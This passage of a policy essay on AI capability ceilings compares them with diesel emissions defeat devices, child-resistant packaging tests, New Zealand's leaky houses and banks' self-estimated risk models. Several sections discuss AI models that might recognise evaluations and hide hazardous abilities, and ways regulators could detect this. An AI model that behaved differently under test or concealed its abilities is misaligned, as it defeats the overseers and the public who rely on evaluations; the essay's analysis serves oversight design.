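The law should also state that the regulator can repeat the review, how often it can do so, and what evidence would justify an extra one. Testers may within months find a better way to draw out a model's abilities, and an AI company would have an incentive to argue from the law's silence, as the EPA is doing now. For an open-weight model, a worse result in a later review could change the rules only for the next release, so the first review would need a wide safety margin.

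## Diesel engines that behaved differently under test

The sulfur cap worked because instruments measured the gas in each smokestack all year. Cars and trucks don't carry such instruments, so regulators rely mainly on laboratory tests of a few examples before sale. Vehicle emissions limits are therefore the closest precedent for a capability ceiling, which would also depend on a designated test before release. In two American cases, diesel engines passed the official test and then polluted far more on the road.

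Both cases concerned nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog and soot and can aggravate asthma. To test a car, technicians put it on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and follow a fixed schedule of speeds. The main American schedule imitates 11 miles of city driving in 31 minutes. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that regulators publish the schedule so that independent laboratories can repeat the test fairly. But a manufacturer who knows the schedule can program an engine to behave differently during the test.

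### Truck engines that changed on the highway

In October 1998, seven companies that made 95% of America's heavy diesel engines agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle charges that they had evaded the emissions test for truck engines. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) reports that the engines met the limit during the EPA's 20-minute test but emitted up to three times that limit on the highway. The government estimated that 1.3 million engines had released more than 1.3 million excess tons of nitrogen oxides in 1998 alone, about 6% of that year's emissions from cars, trucks and industry. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

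The software changed the timing of fuel injection, according to settlement notices in the Federal Register (1998). Injecting fuel earlier improves fuel economy but produces more nitrogen oxides. Because the test imitated city traffic, an engine that had run at a steady speed for some time was almost certainly on a highway. The software could therefore switch to the more economical timing without detecting laboratory equipment.

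That left room to argue about whether the companies had cheated, and they denied it. Caterpillar said it had believed the regulations did not apply to highway driving. *Regulating by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2004) largely takes the companies' side and argues that the EPA had known about the practice for years. It cites a congressional staff report, which found that Mercedes-Benz showed officials in 1991 that a competitor's engine changed its timing after running longer than the test. The EPA said it discovered the problem only in 1997, when it tested one of the engines itself.

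A Caterpillar grant helped fund their paper, which is a reason for caution. But they also cite a 1972 EPA staff paper that recommended improving the test instead of rejecting cars for what they emitted outside it. If a regulator knows that emissions differ outside the test and leaves the test unchanged, firms have a fairly good argument that the law requires only that they pass it.

### Software that recognised the test

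According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for stricter American emissions limits in 2006. When they concluded that they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, they used software that recognised the published test schedule. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had created the code and that Volkswagen had enabled it.

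Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests using clues including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, and the car could emit up to 40 times the legal limit.

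The company later improved the deception. When parts of the exhaust system began to fail around 2012, engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode. In 2014 they made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only after detecting a test, and added a check of the steering wheel's angle. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars through a software update and told regulators the update would improve durability and emissions.

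| | Truck engines (1998 settlement) | Volkswagen (exposed in 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the United States | 1.3 million engines | 590,000 cars |
| Highest emissions on the road | 3 times the limit | 40 times the limit |
| Government penalties | $83.4 million | $4.3 billion |
| Penalty per engine or car | About $64 | About $7,300 |
| Other costs | More than $850 million for cleaner engines, rebuilds, recalls and testing, and $109.5 million for environmental projects | Settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion covering the affected cars |

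### Fuel, soot and the price of compliance

*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a Congressional Research Service report by Yacobucci (2015), explains that changes to a diesel engine that reduce nitrogen oxides tend to increase soot, and that tuning the engine for fuel economy produces more nitrogen oxides. The EPA estimated that the truck makers' software improved fuel economy by 4% to 8%. That would save 600 to 1,200 gallons a year for a truck that burns 15,000, which is a strong selling point. Volkswagen also had to protect its soot filters, which New York's attorney general alleged would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the rules required 120,000.

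Coglianese and Nash argue that this kind of conflict gives firms an incentive to get around whatever test a regulator devises. A developer under a capability ceiling would face a similar conflict, because its customers would still want a model that excels at subjects such as virology.

The limit was achievable. A BMW diesel mostly met it on the road in the tests that exposed Volkswagen, so Yacobucci concludes that technical feasibility did not explain Volkswagen's decision. The truck penalties may have been too small to deter anyone, since the fine of about $64 per engine was probably less than a truck owner saved on fuel in a year.

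### How outsiders found the Volkswagen software

Official checks missed Volkswagen's software for years. In the United States, manufacturers had to test some cars after sale, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Europe relied more on government testing before sale, and its regulators missed the software too. The software responded to laboratory test conditions, so it made little difference who ran the test.

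The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group that had heard of European diesels with high emissions on the road, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in America. The funding was about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The engineers used a portable version of laboratory equipment, about the size of a couple of shoeboxes (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

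*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the second car averaged 0.26 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, about sixteen times its laboratory result of 0.016.

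On fairly flat highway parts of that drive, however, with cruise control on, the car's emissions fell below the legal limit. The car would have passed a road test that covered only those stretches. The team's other routes included city streets and mountain roads, and emissions were generally highest on the mountain roads.

The measurements also did not show what caused the difference. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees used data and presentations to blame innocent mechanical faults, while regulators ran their own tests and asked increasingly detailed questions. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia engineers, says that luck played a major role in the discovery. The system for detecting illegal cars was weak, because it needed luck and a small grant to find 590,000 of them.

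### Bans, disclosure and tests on the road

American law already prohibited defeat devices, meaning parts or software that bypass a vehicle's emission controls. In 1973 the EPA had accused Volkswagen of using them. In 1995 General Motors settled a case over 500,000 Cadillacs that emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on, a condition the official test did not cover. The ban let prosecutors bring charges after somebody had found a device, but it did not make devices easier to detect.

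As Morriss and colleagues describe, the 1998 settlements therefore required truck engines to pass a second laboratory test at 13 steady operating points. They also limited emissions across a wide range of operating conditions to about 1.25 times the usual standard. If the laboratory limit was 4 units, for example, the engine could emit up to 5 anywhere in that range. Some margin is reasonable, since an engine works harder on a steep hill or at high altitude. An engineer at General Motors still objected that the new limits made almost no allowance for a fully loaded truck climbing into the wind on a hot day.

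The settlements also addressed the government's complaint that the companies had not adequately told the EPA about their software. Sealed parts of the agreements listed the engine-control strategies that each company could use for the next few years. The companies could not use any other strategy unless it passed the EPA's screen for defeat devices.

Europe was already preparing to test cars on the road before the Volkswagen scandal broke. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, using European data mostly from members of the working group drafting the new rules. The European Union has since required new cars to pass road tests before approval, and allows emissions in those tests to exceed the laboratory limit by a margin. A week after accusing Volkswagen, America's EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

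Road testing has not solved the problem in America. Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over alleged defeat devices, which Local News Matters describes as the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act. Manufacturers run the road tests for heavy diesel engines and report the results to the EPA. PEER, which campaigns for public employees, has accused the agency of not using its road data. According to the California Energy Commission's *In-Use Emissions Testing and Activity Profiles for On-Road Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trucks in use can sometimes emit more than their design levels. None of this shows how much dirtier the trucks would have been without road tests, but it suggests that someone independent has to run the tests and act on the results.

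### When nobody wrote the deceptive code

The first difference between the Volkswagen case and AI is intention. People at Volkswagen decided to deceive the regulator, and someone wrote the code to do it. An AI model may learn during training to recognise tests without its developer wanting it to. Earlier evidence suggested that some models do recognise them. The developer may not know, so questioning its engineers or reading their emails might reveal nothing.

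A recent English case shows why the legal definition of a defeat device matters. About 1.6 million people are suing carmakers over diesel emissions. In July 2026 the High Court ruled in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) that a defeat device must be intended to make the emission controls work differently during a test. Showing that the controls were less effective on the road was not enough. Both sides agreed that the test limits did not apply outside the test. The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), count prohibited devices in only three of the 20 sample vehicles. The court said a different definition would have covered more devices, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer.

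A capability ceiling that copied the English definition would miss a model that had learned to hide its abilities by accident. The American definition that Contag and colleagues quote fits AI better, because it asks whether a device makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect. An AI version might read:

> A developer shall not release a model whose hazardous ability is materially lower on the designated test than in foreseeable use, whatever the cause of the difference.

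It would be unfair to fine a developer heavily for behaviour it neither intended nor could have detected. The law could block the release in every such case and keep large penalties for deliberate deception.

The other difference is that the engineers in California could measure pollution directly by driving the cars, but no regulator can sample catastrophic misuse in the same way. Suppose a company examined a random million conversations with its model and found no serious attempt to make a weapon. The true rate could still be as high as about three per million (the 95% upper bound), or about 3,000 attempts in a billion conversations. Even if the true number were zero, regulators would learn little from it about how much the model could help the first person who tried.

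The nearest equivalent to a road test would be to repeat capability tests on the released product through an ordinary customer's account. This would show what the model and its safeguards do in the form people use, though the score would still be a proxy.

### Which remedies would work on models

Unannounced tests would help stop developers from cheating, because a company cannot prepare a special version of its model if it does not know when the regulator will test it or from which account. They would be less effective if the model can recognise tests, because the questions may reveal that it is being tested.

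Testing under varied conditions is therefore more useful. Testers could ask for the same knowledge in an exam question, in a request to correct a laboratory notebook and in a long task with software tools. If a model scored 25% on the exam but 45% on the notebook version, the regulator would have a reason to investigate, as California's regulator did when emissions differed between the laboratory and the road. The gap would not prove concealment, since one format may be easier. The English court had similar trouble with diesel emissions and found no entirely satisfactory way to isolate the effect of a particular engine setting. As the flat stretches of highway suggest, adding conditions does not help if the model behaves well in all of them.

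Access to internals worked well for engines. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software and found potential defeat devices in 406. But engineers had written that software, the team had documents describing what each part did, and the program looked for a kind of device the team already understood. A language model has no readable line of code that makes it behave differently in a test. Inspectors can study its internal activity, but they can't expect as clear an answer.

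The approved lists in the truck settlements would be easier to copy. A regulator could require developers to declare every filter, instruction and training step that makes a model respond differently to different users or situations, including any training on questions like those in the test. An undeclared measure would be a violation even if nobody could prove its purpose. The regulator could keep the list secret, as the court did with the truck engines, so that attackers could not use it. Some of Volkswagen's obligations would also apply to AI developers with little change. EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement* required the company to separate the people who test cars from those who design them, set up a whistleblower system and pay for an independent auditor.

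The law would also have to protect outside researchers by giving approved testers a right of access to models. The West Virginia team could test a car without Volkswagen's permission, but a researcher who asks a commercial model for help with dangerous biology will probably trigger its safeguards and might lose the account.

Monitoring after release is only useful if the regulator can act on what it finds. Volkswagen had to fix or remove from the road at least 85% of the affected cars, and the EPA expected the approved repairs to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 80% to 90% in most of the cars with smaller engines. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, which is much easier than recalling cars, but a developer of open-weight models can't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Where a model can be replaced, the regulator should test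 the replacement too, since Volkswagen used a software update to improve its deception.

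## Medicine caps and New Zealand's leaky houses

Volkswagen's cars passed the official test because their software could tell a laboratory from a road, whereas a medicine cap works the same way in a test as it does at home. The American rule on child-resistant caps is one of the more successful performance standards. A New Zealand building code also left the method open, but it ended with tens of thousands of leaking houses. Much of the difference was how long it took to detect a failure. A ten-minute test could show whether a child could open a cap, but a badly designed wall took years to rot.

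### A rule that names no cap

Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970 to keep small children from swallowing medicines and household chemicals. Packaging under the Act must be significantly difficult for children under five to open and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". The U.S. Code's *Special packaging standards* lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency in charge, set any feasible and appropriate standard, but does not let it prescribe a specific design. A firm can therefore sell a cap that users push and turn, a cap with arrows to line up, or a sealed blister for each pill.

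The Commission therefore had to define success with a test. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) gives the steps, starting with the children:

1. An adult opens and recloses each package out of the children's sight, because a cap straight from the factory may be tighter than one at home.
2. A tester takes two children aged 42 to 51 months to a quiet spot in a familiar place, such as their nursery school, and asks them to open identical packages. They have five minutes, and may talk, watch each other, and bang or pry the package.
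3. If either child has not succeeded, the tester opens another package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how.
4. The tester tells any pair in which a child has not tried using teeth that they may do so, and gives them five more minutes.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Poison prevention packaging standards* (2015) require that at least 85% of the children tested fail to open the package before being shown how, and that at least 80% still have not opened it by the end of the test.

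The number of children depends on how close the result is. Testers start with 50 and add further groups of 50 only while the answer is unclear. These are the limits for the full ten minutes (the first five minutes have their own, stricter limits):

| Children tested so far | Openings: package passes | Openings: test 50 more | Openings: package fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–5 | 6–14 | 15 or more |
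| 100 | 6–15 | 16–24 | 25 or more |
| 150 | 16–25 | 26–34 | 35 or more |
| 200 | 26–40 | – | 41 or more |

If exactly 20% of all children could open a package, it would have about a 5% chance of passing and a 6% chance of failing under these limits after the first 50 children, so the testers would nearly always go on to a larger sample. They need only the first group to pass a very good package or fail a very bad one.

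The other half of the test uses 100 adults aged 50 to 70, 70% of them women. They get only the printed instructions a customer would get. To succeed, an adult must open one package within five minutes, then open and properly close an identical one within a minute. At least 90% must succeed. Those who can't open the first package try two ordinary containers, and the tester replaces anyone who can't open those either.

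With some designs, nobody can see whether an adult has closed the package properly, so the Commission's staff give the closed packages to children. If the children open more than 20% of them, the excess counts against the adult score.

### Why the adults got older

The adult test used to be much easier. Until January 1998, the panel consisted of people aged 18 to 45, who had a single five-minute period. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) shows why this was a mistake, reporting that between 22% and 64% of people in that age group, depending on the design, had difficulty using packages that had passed the test. The two hardest designs scored 95.3% and 92.5% with the younger adults, but 79.8% and 76.8% with people aged 51 to 70.

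In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left a child-resistant cap off, 389 had moved the contents to another container and 232 had replaced the cap with an ordinary one. In each group, between 42% and 59% gave the difficulty of the packaging as the reason. Testing the caps on adults therefore protects children too, because children can get at the medicine more easily when adults leave the cap off.

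The newer designs that the Commission tested were 97% to 100% child-resistant, and 95% to 99% of people aged 60 to 75 could use them. Some manufacturers reasonably objected that a package that is easier for adults would also be easier for children, but that trade-off was partly a result of old designs. Few firms had switched because the old test did not require it. One manufacturer told the Commission that it would be foolish to invest millions in a better cap while competitors could still sell ones that needed force or tools. Like the utilities that bought 90% scrubbers, packaging firms mostly improved only as much as the rule required.

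The Commission took fifteen years to correct its test. It first announced its concerns in 1983, proposed a new test in 1990 and did not require packages to pass it until 1998. An AI regulator would have to fix a faulty test much faster.

### How many children the caps saved

*The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (Rodgers, 1996) gives the best estimate of the benefit. Rodgers compared deaths among children under five before and after prescription drugs came under the rule in 1974, allowing for changes in how many drugs people took and for the long-term trend towards greater safety. He found 1.40 fewer deaths a year per million children, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.95. That comes to about 460 deaths prevented by 1992, or a death rate 45% lower than expected without the rule. Scaling the total by the interval gives a range of roughly 280 to 640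 deaths.

The evidence on aspirin is less favorable. The US CDC reported that deaths of young children from aspirin and its substitutes fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978, but this does not show that the cap rule caused the fall. An economic analysis published in 1984 found that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, and that the rate at which children swallowed painkillers had shifted upward since 1972. It suggested that parents had become less careful with medicines in general, including those without protective caps.

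Both findings can be right, because one concerns deaths from prescription drugs and the other poisonings from aspirin and similar products. When a commenter raised the danger of false security in 1995, the Consumer Product Safety Commission replied that it knew of no evidence of this from the early years of the caps. This was an odd reply, since the aspirin analysis had come out eleven years earlier. On balance, Rodgers's result still seems good evidence that the caps worked, but a regulator should watch for false security among AI developers too, because a company whose model has passed an official test may put less effort into monitoring how people use it.

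### A floor to go with the ceiling

A capability ceiling resembles the children's half of the packaging test. An AI law could add the adults' half:

> A model shall score no higher than the permitted level on a test of hazardous biological and chemical ability, and no lower than the required level on a test of legitimate biology, chemistry and medicine.

The floor would make developers account for harmless material lost to filtering. It would also have a safety purpose, for the same reason the adult test does. A vaccine researcher who finds a filtered model useless might go back to an older, unfiltered one, or put the missing knowledge back at little cost.

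Another advantage is that, if testers use the same prompts, tools and effort for both exams, weak elicitation would lower the legitimate score as well as the hazardous one, and the model might fail as a result. This would not catch a model that underperforms only on dangerous questions, so testers would still need the other checks.

The hard part would be choosing questions for the floor. If they covered biology in general, a model could do well on botany and anatomy after losing most of its virology, and the floor would protect very little. The questions would have to come from fields close to the hazardous ones, such as vaccine design and gene therapy. But if the two exams relied on the same facts, no model could pass both. Packaging designers can avoid this problem because an adult can read the instructions on the cap and a young child can't, but a model has the same knowledge whoever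 is asking.

The packaging law makes exceptions for adults who can't use the caps. A manufacturer may sell one size of a nonprescription product in ordinary packaging, with a warning label, if it also sells a popular size in child-resistant packaging. Patients can ask for their prescriptions in ordinary bottles. The closest AI equivalent would be a less restricted model for vetted biologists. It would need stricter checks than the packaging exceptions do, because someone with a dangerous model can threaten people outside their own household.

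The details of the medicine cap test are worth copying too. Testers show children how to open the package and tell them they can use their teeth. This is a form of elicitation, and the regulation prescribes the tester's exact words. The Consumer Product Safety Commission kept the sentence about teeth because children may be shy about biting things in front of a stranger. An AI protocol could likewise specify a plain question, then a second attempt after worked examples, with a limit for each stage. It could also start with a short exam and add questions only if the score is close to the limit.

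The regulation also requires packages to keep working for as many openings as normal use involves. For an open-weight model, that would mean testing it after the kind of further training users commonly do, as well as after a deliberate attack.

However, the packaging rule tolerates a failure rate that would be far too high for AI. Up to one child in five can open an approved package. That is acceptable because the package only has to delay a child until an adult notices, and each failure endangers one child. The panel also falls slightly short of a worst case because, although it is older than the two-year-olds involved in almost half of poisonings, it leaves out children of 52 to 59 months, the most capable of those at risk. Leaving out the most capable attackers would be harder to justify in an AI test, since one of them might kill thousands of people.

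### How the houses rotted

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with the Building Act 1991 and a new code that took effect in January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the reform had been in preparation since about the late 1970s and resembled changes in Britain, Japan and Australia. The government wanted cheaper and more inventive building. Builders could use what the law called an alternative solution if tests, expert advice or comparison with approved documents showed that it met the code.

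New Zealand's building code required buildings to last and to resist outside moisture, by any adequate method. Its weatherproofing requirements were thin, though it is slightly too strong to say that it had none. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, reports that an inquiry known as the Hunn Report found too little detail on outside moisture, no objective about providing shelter and no approved methods for making buildings watertight.

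From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular, partly because it allowed a larger house on expensive city land. These houses had no eaves to keep rain off the walls. Builders covered the timber frames with continuous sheets of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, often without leaving a cavity behind them for water to drain away. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. New Zealand is much wetter than the Mediterranean, and its heavy rain often comes with strong wind. The wind drove water into cracks and joints, where it was trapped and rotted the frames.

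Any one of the older features might have saved many of these houses. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, point out that the industry adopted the new style and the untreated timber separately and for different reasons, so the houses lost their defences one at a time. Even people who warned about individual changes did not foresee their combined effect. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they added a search tool in one release, loosened a model's refusals in the next, and tested each change only on its own.

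The inspection system was unlikely to catch the problem. The Act let private certifiers compete with local councils, and councils had to accept the certificates these firms issued. The Act did not require inspections during construction. Developers could choose where to build and who would approve the result, and many councils were reluctant to be strict because they wanted the development. May describes a race to the bottom that was worst for unconventional designs. The certifiers were often poorly trained, and neither they nor the councils had much guidance on how to judge a new type of wall.

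### What the failure cost

Early reports put the number of affected homes at up to 18,000. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose figures Layton reports, estimated that 22,000 to 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had problems. Its consensus figure was 42,000 homes and $11.3 billion in repairs and related costs, in 2008 New Zealand dollars. Building Today's *Weathertightness* reports that a panel including homeowners' representatives and building surveyors had told officials to expect 89,000 failures and almost $23 billion in costs, which officials thought was probably an overstatement.

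The consensus figures work out to about $269,000 per home and the panel's to about $258,000, so the disagreement was almost entirely about how many houses would fail. Sixteen years after the code took effect, the top of the official range for that number was still four times the bottom.

Owners could sue builders, designers and councils, but many of the companies no longer existed by the time the damage appeared. Each party at fault was liable for the shares of those who couldn't pay, so councils, which could raise taxes, faced much of the bill. The national government later agreed to pay a quarter of an owner's approved repair costs, with a participating council paying another quarter, if the owner gave up the right to sue them. Taxpayers who had nothing to do with the houses therefore paid for part of the damage.

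The Building Act 2004 made the rules somewhat more prescriptive. It also required everyone who approves buildings to be accredited and registered, and put extra conditions on private firms. When Layton was writing, around 2011, there were 69 registered councils and no registered private firms.

### The standard or its enforcement

May thinks the leaks would probably have happened even if New Zealand had kept prescriptive rules for builders, though a better system would have detected them before they became a crisis. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with new claddings under more prescriptive rules. Vancouver suspended use of the cladding until Canada had updated its code, while American homeowners sued manufacturers and the model building code gained new requirements. May blames New Zealand's government, which wanted to spend less on enforcement and trusted the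 market to correct bad building. Both official inquiries also supported keeping performance standards.

May is convincing about where the leaks came from. But the standard is harder to separate from its enforcement than he suggests, because a rule that allows any adequate method requires someone competent to judge each new one. A government that adopts the rule to reduce regulation may not want to pay for that person. May himself calls accountability for results the Achilles' heel of performance-based regulation.

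Zuccollo and Hensen question whether the reform did more harm than good. They rely on Layton's rough cost-benefit analysis, which starts with a repair bill of $11.3 billion, or $5.6 billion in 1991 prices. Discounting the costs that arose years later and making other adjustments reduces this to a net cost of about $1.4 billion in 1991 terms. The new rules would have paid for themselves if they had raised productivity by 1.8% a year.

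This usefully qualifies the headline figure, but it shows how large the gain would have had to be, not whether builders achieved it. Zuccollo and Hensen say only that the evidence of a net loss is inconclusive, and they accept that a different system might have brought the benefits of innovation without the leaks. The reasoning also applies poorly to AI. People can pay to repair rotten walls, and cheaper houses elsewhere can reasonably count against the cost, but few would accept cheaper AI services as compensation for an epidemic.

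More usefully, they argue that a law will not last if it has no plan for large losses that fall on a small group. They discuss treating a new method as an experiment, for instance by allowing a thousand houses of a new design and watching them before approving more. They doubt this would work for houses, which take too long to fail. It suits AI models that stay on a company's servers somewhat better, since the company can start with a few vetted users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once a company releases a model's weights openly, it can no longer limit who uses the model or withdraw it.

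The American packaging rule also relies on private testing, so private testing alone does not explain why New Zealand failed. Commercial firms run the American panels, and the regulation only recommends that manufacturers send their results to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But the protocol is exact enough for another laboratory to repeat. According to the Commission, four testing agencies each ran four panels of older adults on the same two types of package. One agency recorded significantly higher scores for one of the types, though no panel fell below the 90% pass mark. New Zealand certifiers who disagreed about a wall had no comparable way to settle whether it would leak.

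An AI regulator could write an exam as exact as the packaging test, and other laboratories could repeat it, but it would be much harder to show that a model that passes is safe. The packaging test measures whether children can open the package, which is what the rule is meant to prevent. A virology exam would measure how well a model answers questions, which is only indirect evidence of whether it could help someone attack a city.

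### A published method that the law accepts

New Zealand's Building Industry Authority, created by the 1991 Act, could publish methods that were deemed to comply with the code. Builders could use these methods, called acceptable solutions, or devise their own and prove that they worked. American fire-safety codes offer a similar choice, but there the prescriptive methods came first. As May describes, designers can depart from those methods if they show that a building would perform well enough in eight specified fire scenarios.

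Applied to AI, the arrangement might read:

> No developer shall release a model whose hazardous ability exceeds the permitted level. The regulator shall presume that a model meets this limit if the developer filtered its pretraining data by the published procedure and kept the required records.

This would suit a small developer, which could follow the procedure and know it had complied without hiring virologists to test its model. A large company with a better method could skip the procedure and show by testing that its method works. Large firms would probably use that option more, since they can better afford to develop alternatives. That is mildly unfair, but less so than making every developer pay for the expensive tests.

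The presumption would be only as reliable as the approved procedure. The regulator would need to give registered developers an actual classifier, with its threshold and keyword list, because an instruction to "filter hazardous material" would fit filters that had very uneven results in the experiments. It would have to train models on the filtered data and measure how much hazardous knowledge remained. Then it should limit the presumption to models of about the size and type it had tested, since a filter that works for a small text model may do much less for a large one that also processes images.

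The law would also have to specify whether evidence can overturn the presumption. If no evidence can overturn it, the capability ceiling no longer applies to developers who follow the procedure, and they are simply under a filtering mandate. If any later test can overturn it, following the procedure gives them little certainty. A sensible compromise would be to give every filtered model a cheap exam before release, including an attempt at retraining if its weights will be public. Expensive trials would be required only if the model did badly or the developer had used another method.

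New Zealand's experience suggests two further terms. The regulator should choose who tests models that rely on a method other than the published procedure, so that developers can't pick a lenient tester. It should also be able to suspend the published procedure as soon as evidence against it emerges, as Vancouver did with its cladding.

The statute should also assign responsibility in advance. A 2009 review that Layton describes found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the job of whoever approved the building. If a filtered AI model helped an attacker, its developer would likewise point out that the government had approved the filter.

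Approved methods also rest on assumptions that can prove false. Zuccollo and Hensen cite the Christchurch earthquake, which showed how poorly people had understood the ground beneath houses that complied with prescriptive codes. Filtering relies on the assumption that a model learns dangerous things mainly from documents that the filter can recognise. If more capable models began to work out the missing knowledge from ordinary science, a developer could follow the filtering procedure perfectly and still release a model over the capability limit.

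## Bank capital and the banks' own risk models

Packaging firms send their caps to testing agencies, and New Zealand's builders needed outside approval, but from 2007 banking regulators let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans. Those estimates determined how much capital each bank needed to absorb losses. Economists have since compared them with actual default rates. AI developers are in a similar position to the banks because they mostly design, run and report their own capability evaluations, and they would benefit from a low score under a capability ceiling.

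### What a bank gains from a low estimate

A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, such as customers' deposits. The rest is capital, which comes from shareholders and past profits. When a borrower fails to repay, the loss reduces capital first, so depositors lose nothing until the capital is gone. Without regulation, shareholders would often choose too little capital, because governments insure deposits and tend to rescue large banks. The shareholders of a risky bank therefore keep the profits in good years, while other people bear part of the losses in bad ones.

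Regulators therefore set a minimum, which is higher for riskier loans. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes the international standards, and each country then puts them into its own law. Its first agreement, Basel I, dates from 1988. It gave each type of asset a fixed risk weight between 0% and 100%. Ordinary loans to companies had a weight of 100%, and the requirement was

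> capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

For a loan of 100 to a company, that is 100 × 100% × 8% = 8. The bank could borrow the other 92.

Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let approved banks calculate the weight from their own estimate of how likely the borrower was to default within a year. The table applies both agreements to the same loan of 100, using figures from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021).

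| Rule | Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital for a loan of 100 | Loans that 8 of capital can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | Not used | 100% | 8.0 | 100 |
| Basel II, bank's own model | 0.54% | 76% | 6.1 | 131 |
| Basel II, bank's own model | 0.38% | 65% | 5.2 | 154 |
| Basel II, bank's own model | 0.06% | About 24% | 1.9 | About 420 |

At the lowest risk estimate, a given amount of shareholders' money supports more than four times as much lending as under Basel I. Required capital also changes fastest with the estimate for the safest borrowers, so a bank reduces its requirement most by lowering an estimate that is already low.

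### The defence of internal models

Regulators had good reason to give up fixed weights, which encouraged banks to make the riskiest loans within each category. Suppose one company has a 0.1% chance of defaulting and pays 3% interest, while another has a 3% chance and pays 7%. Under Basel I the bank needs capital equal to 8% of either loan, so it will usually prefer the second, which earns more even after the extra defaults. A bank could therefore become much more dangerous without any change in its official capital ratio. A model that assigns more capital to the riskier company removes the incentive to prefer that loan. Banks also know their borrowers better than officials do.

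In Germany, a bank had to show that it had used a risk model internally for at least three years. Supervisors examined each model before approving it, and the bank then had to check it every year against actual defaults.

Behn and colleagues found that the approved models were better than the models still awaiting approval at telling borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate the risk of every one, and the capital requirement depends on the estimated level of risk.

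### Estimates that counted and estimates that did not

German supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, which created something close to an experiment. For several years, the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimate and others that still had fixed weights, and it had to report an estimate for both. Behn and colleagues used central bank records from 2008 to 2012 on the 45 German banks that had adopted the new system.

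Where banks' default estimates affected their capital, the estimates were too low every year, averaging 1.8% while actual default rates ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%. The other estimates matched the default rate in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards. The financial crisis affected both groups, so it does not easily explain why only the first group's estimates were too low. The researchers also compared estimates for the same company in the same year, when one bank's capital depended on the estimate and another's did not. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

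The errors were largest where a low estimate saved the most capital:

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital required for a loan of 100 | Capital required if the bank had used actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

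Even honest banks would produce part of this pattern, because some noisy estimates are too low by chance, and sorting loans by estimate groups those in the first row. But the last row should then contain estimates that are too high, and the estimates there were also too low. Using actual default rates for all the loans in the table would have required another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

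The interest rates banks charged suggest they knew that loans were riskier than their models estimated. On the smaller set of loans for which the researchers could work out interest rates, banks charged an average of 8.8% where their models set the capital requirement and 7.9% where they did not. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower risk estimates for the same company.

A more innocent explanation is that a company looking for a loan may go to whichever bank's model is most optimistic about it, since that bank can offer the best terms. A bank could then end up with loans whose risk its model underestimates, without meaning to. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but think the interest rates show that banks knew of the errors. They do not allege fraud. Banks did not lower their estimates on existing loans when a new model took effect, a change supervisors would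 have noticed. The errors were worse on loans made after the reform, perhaps because loan officers stopped recording bad impressions of borrowers that would not show up in the accounts.

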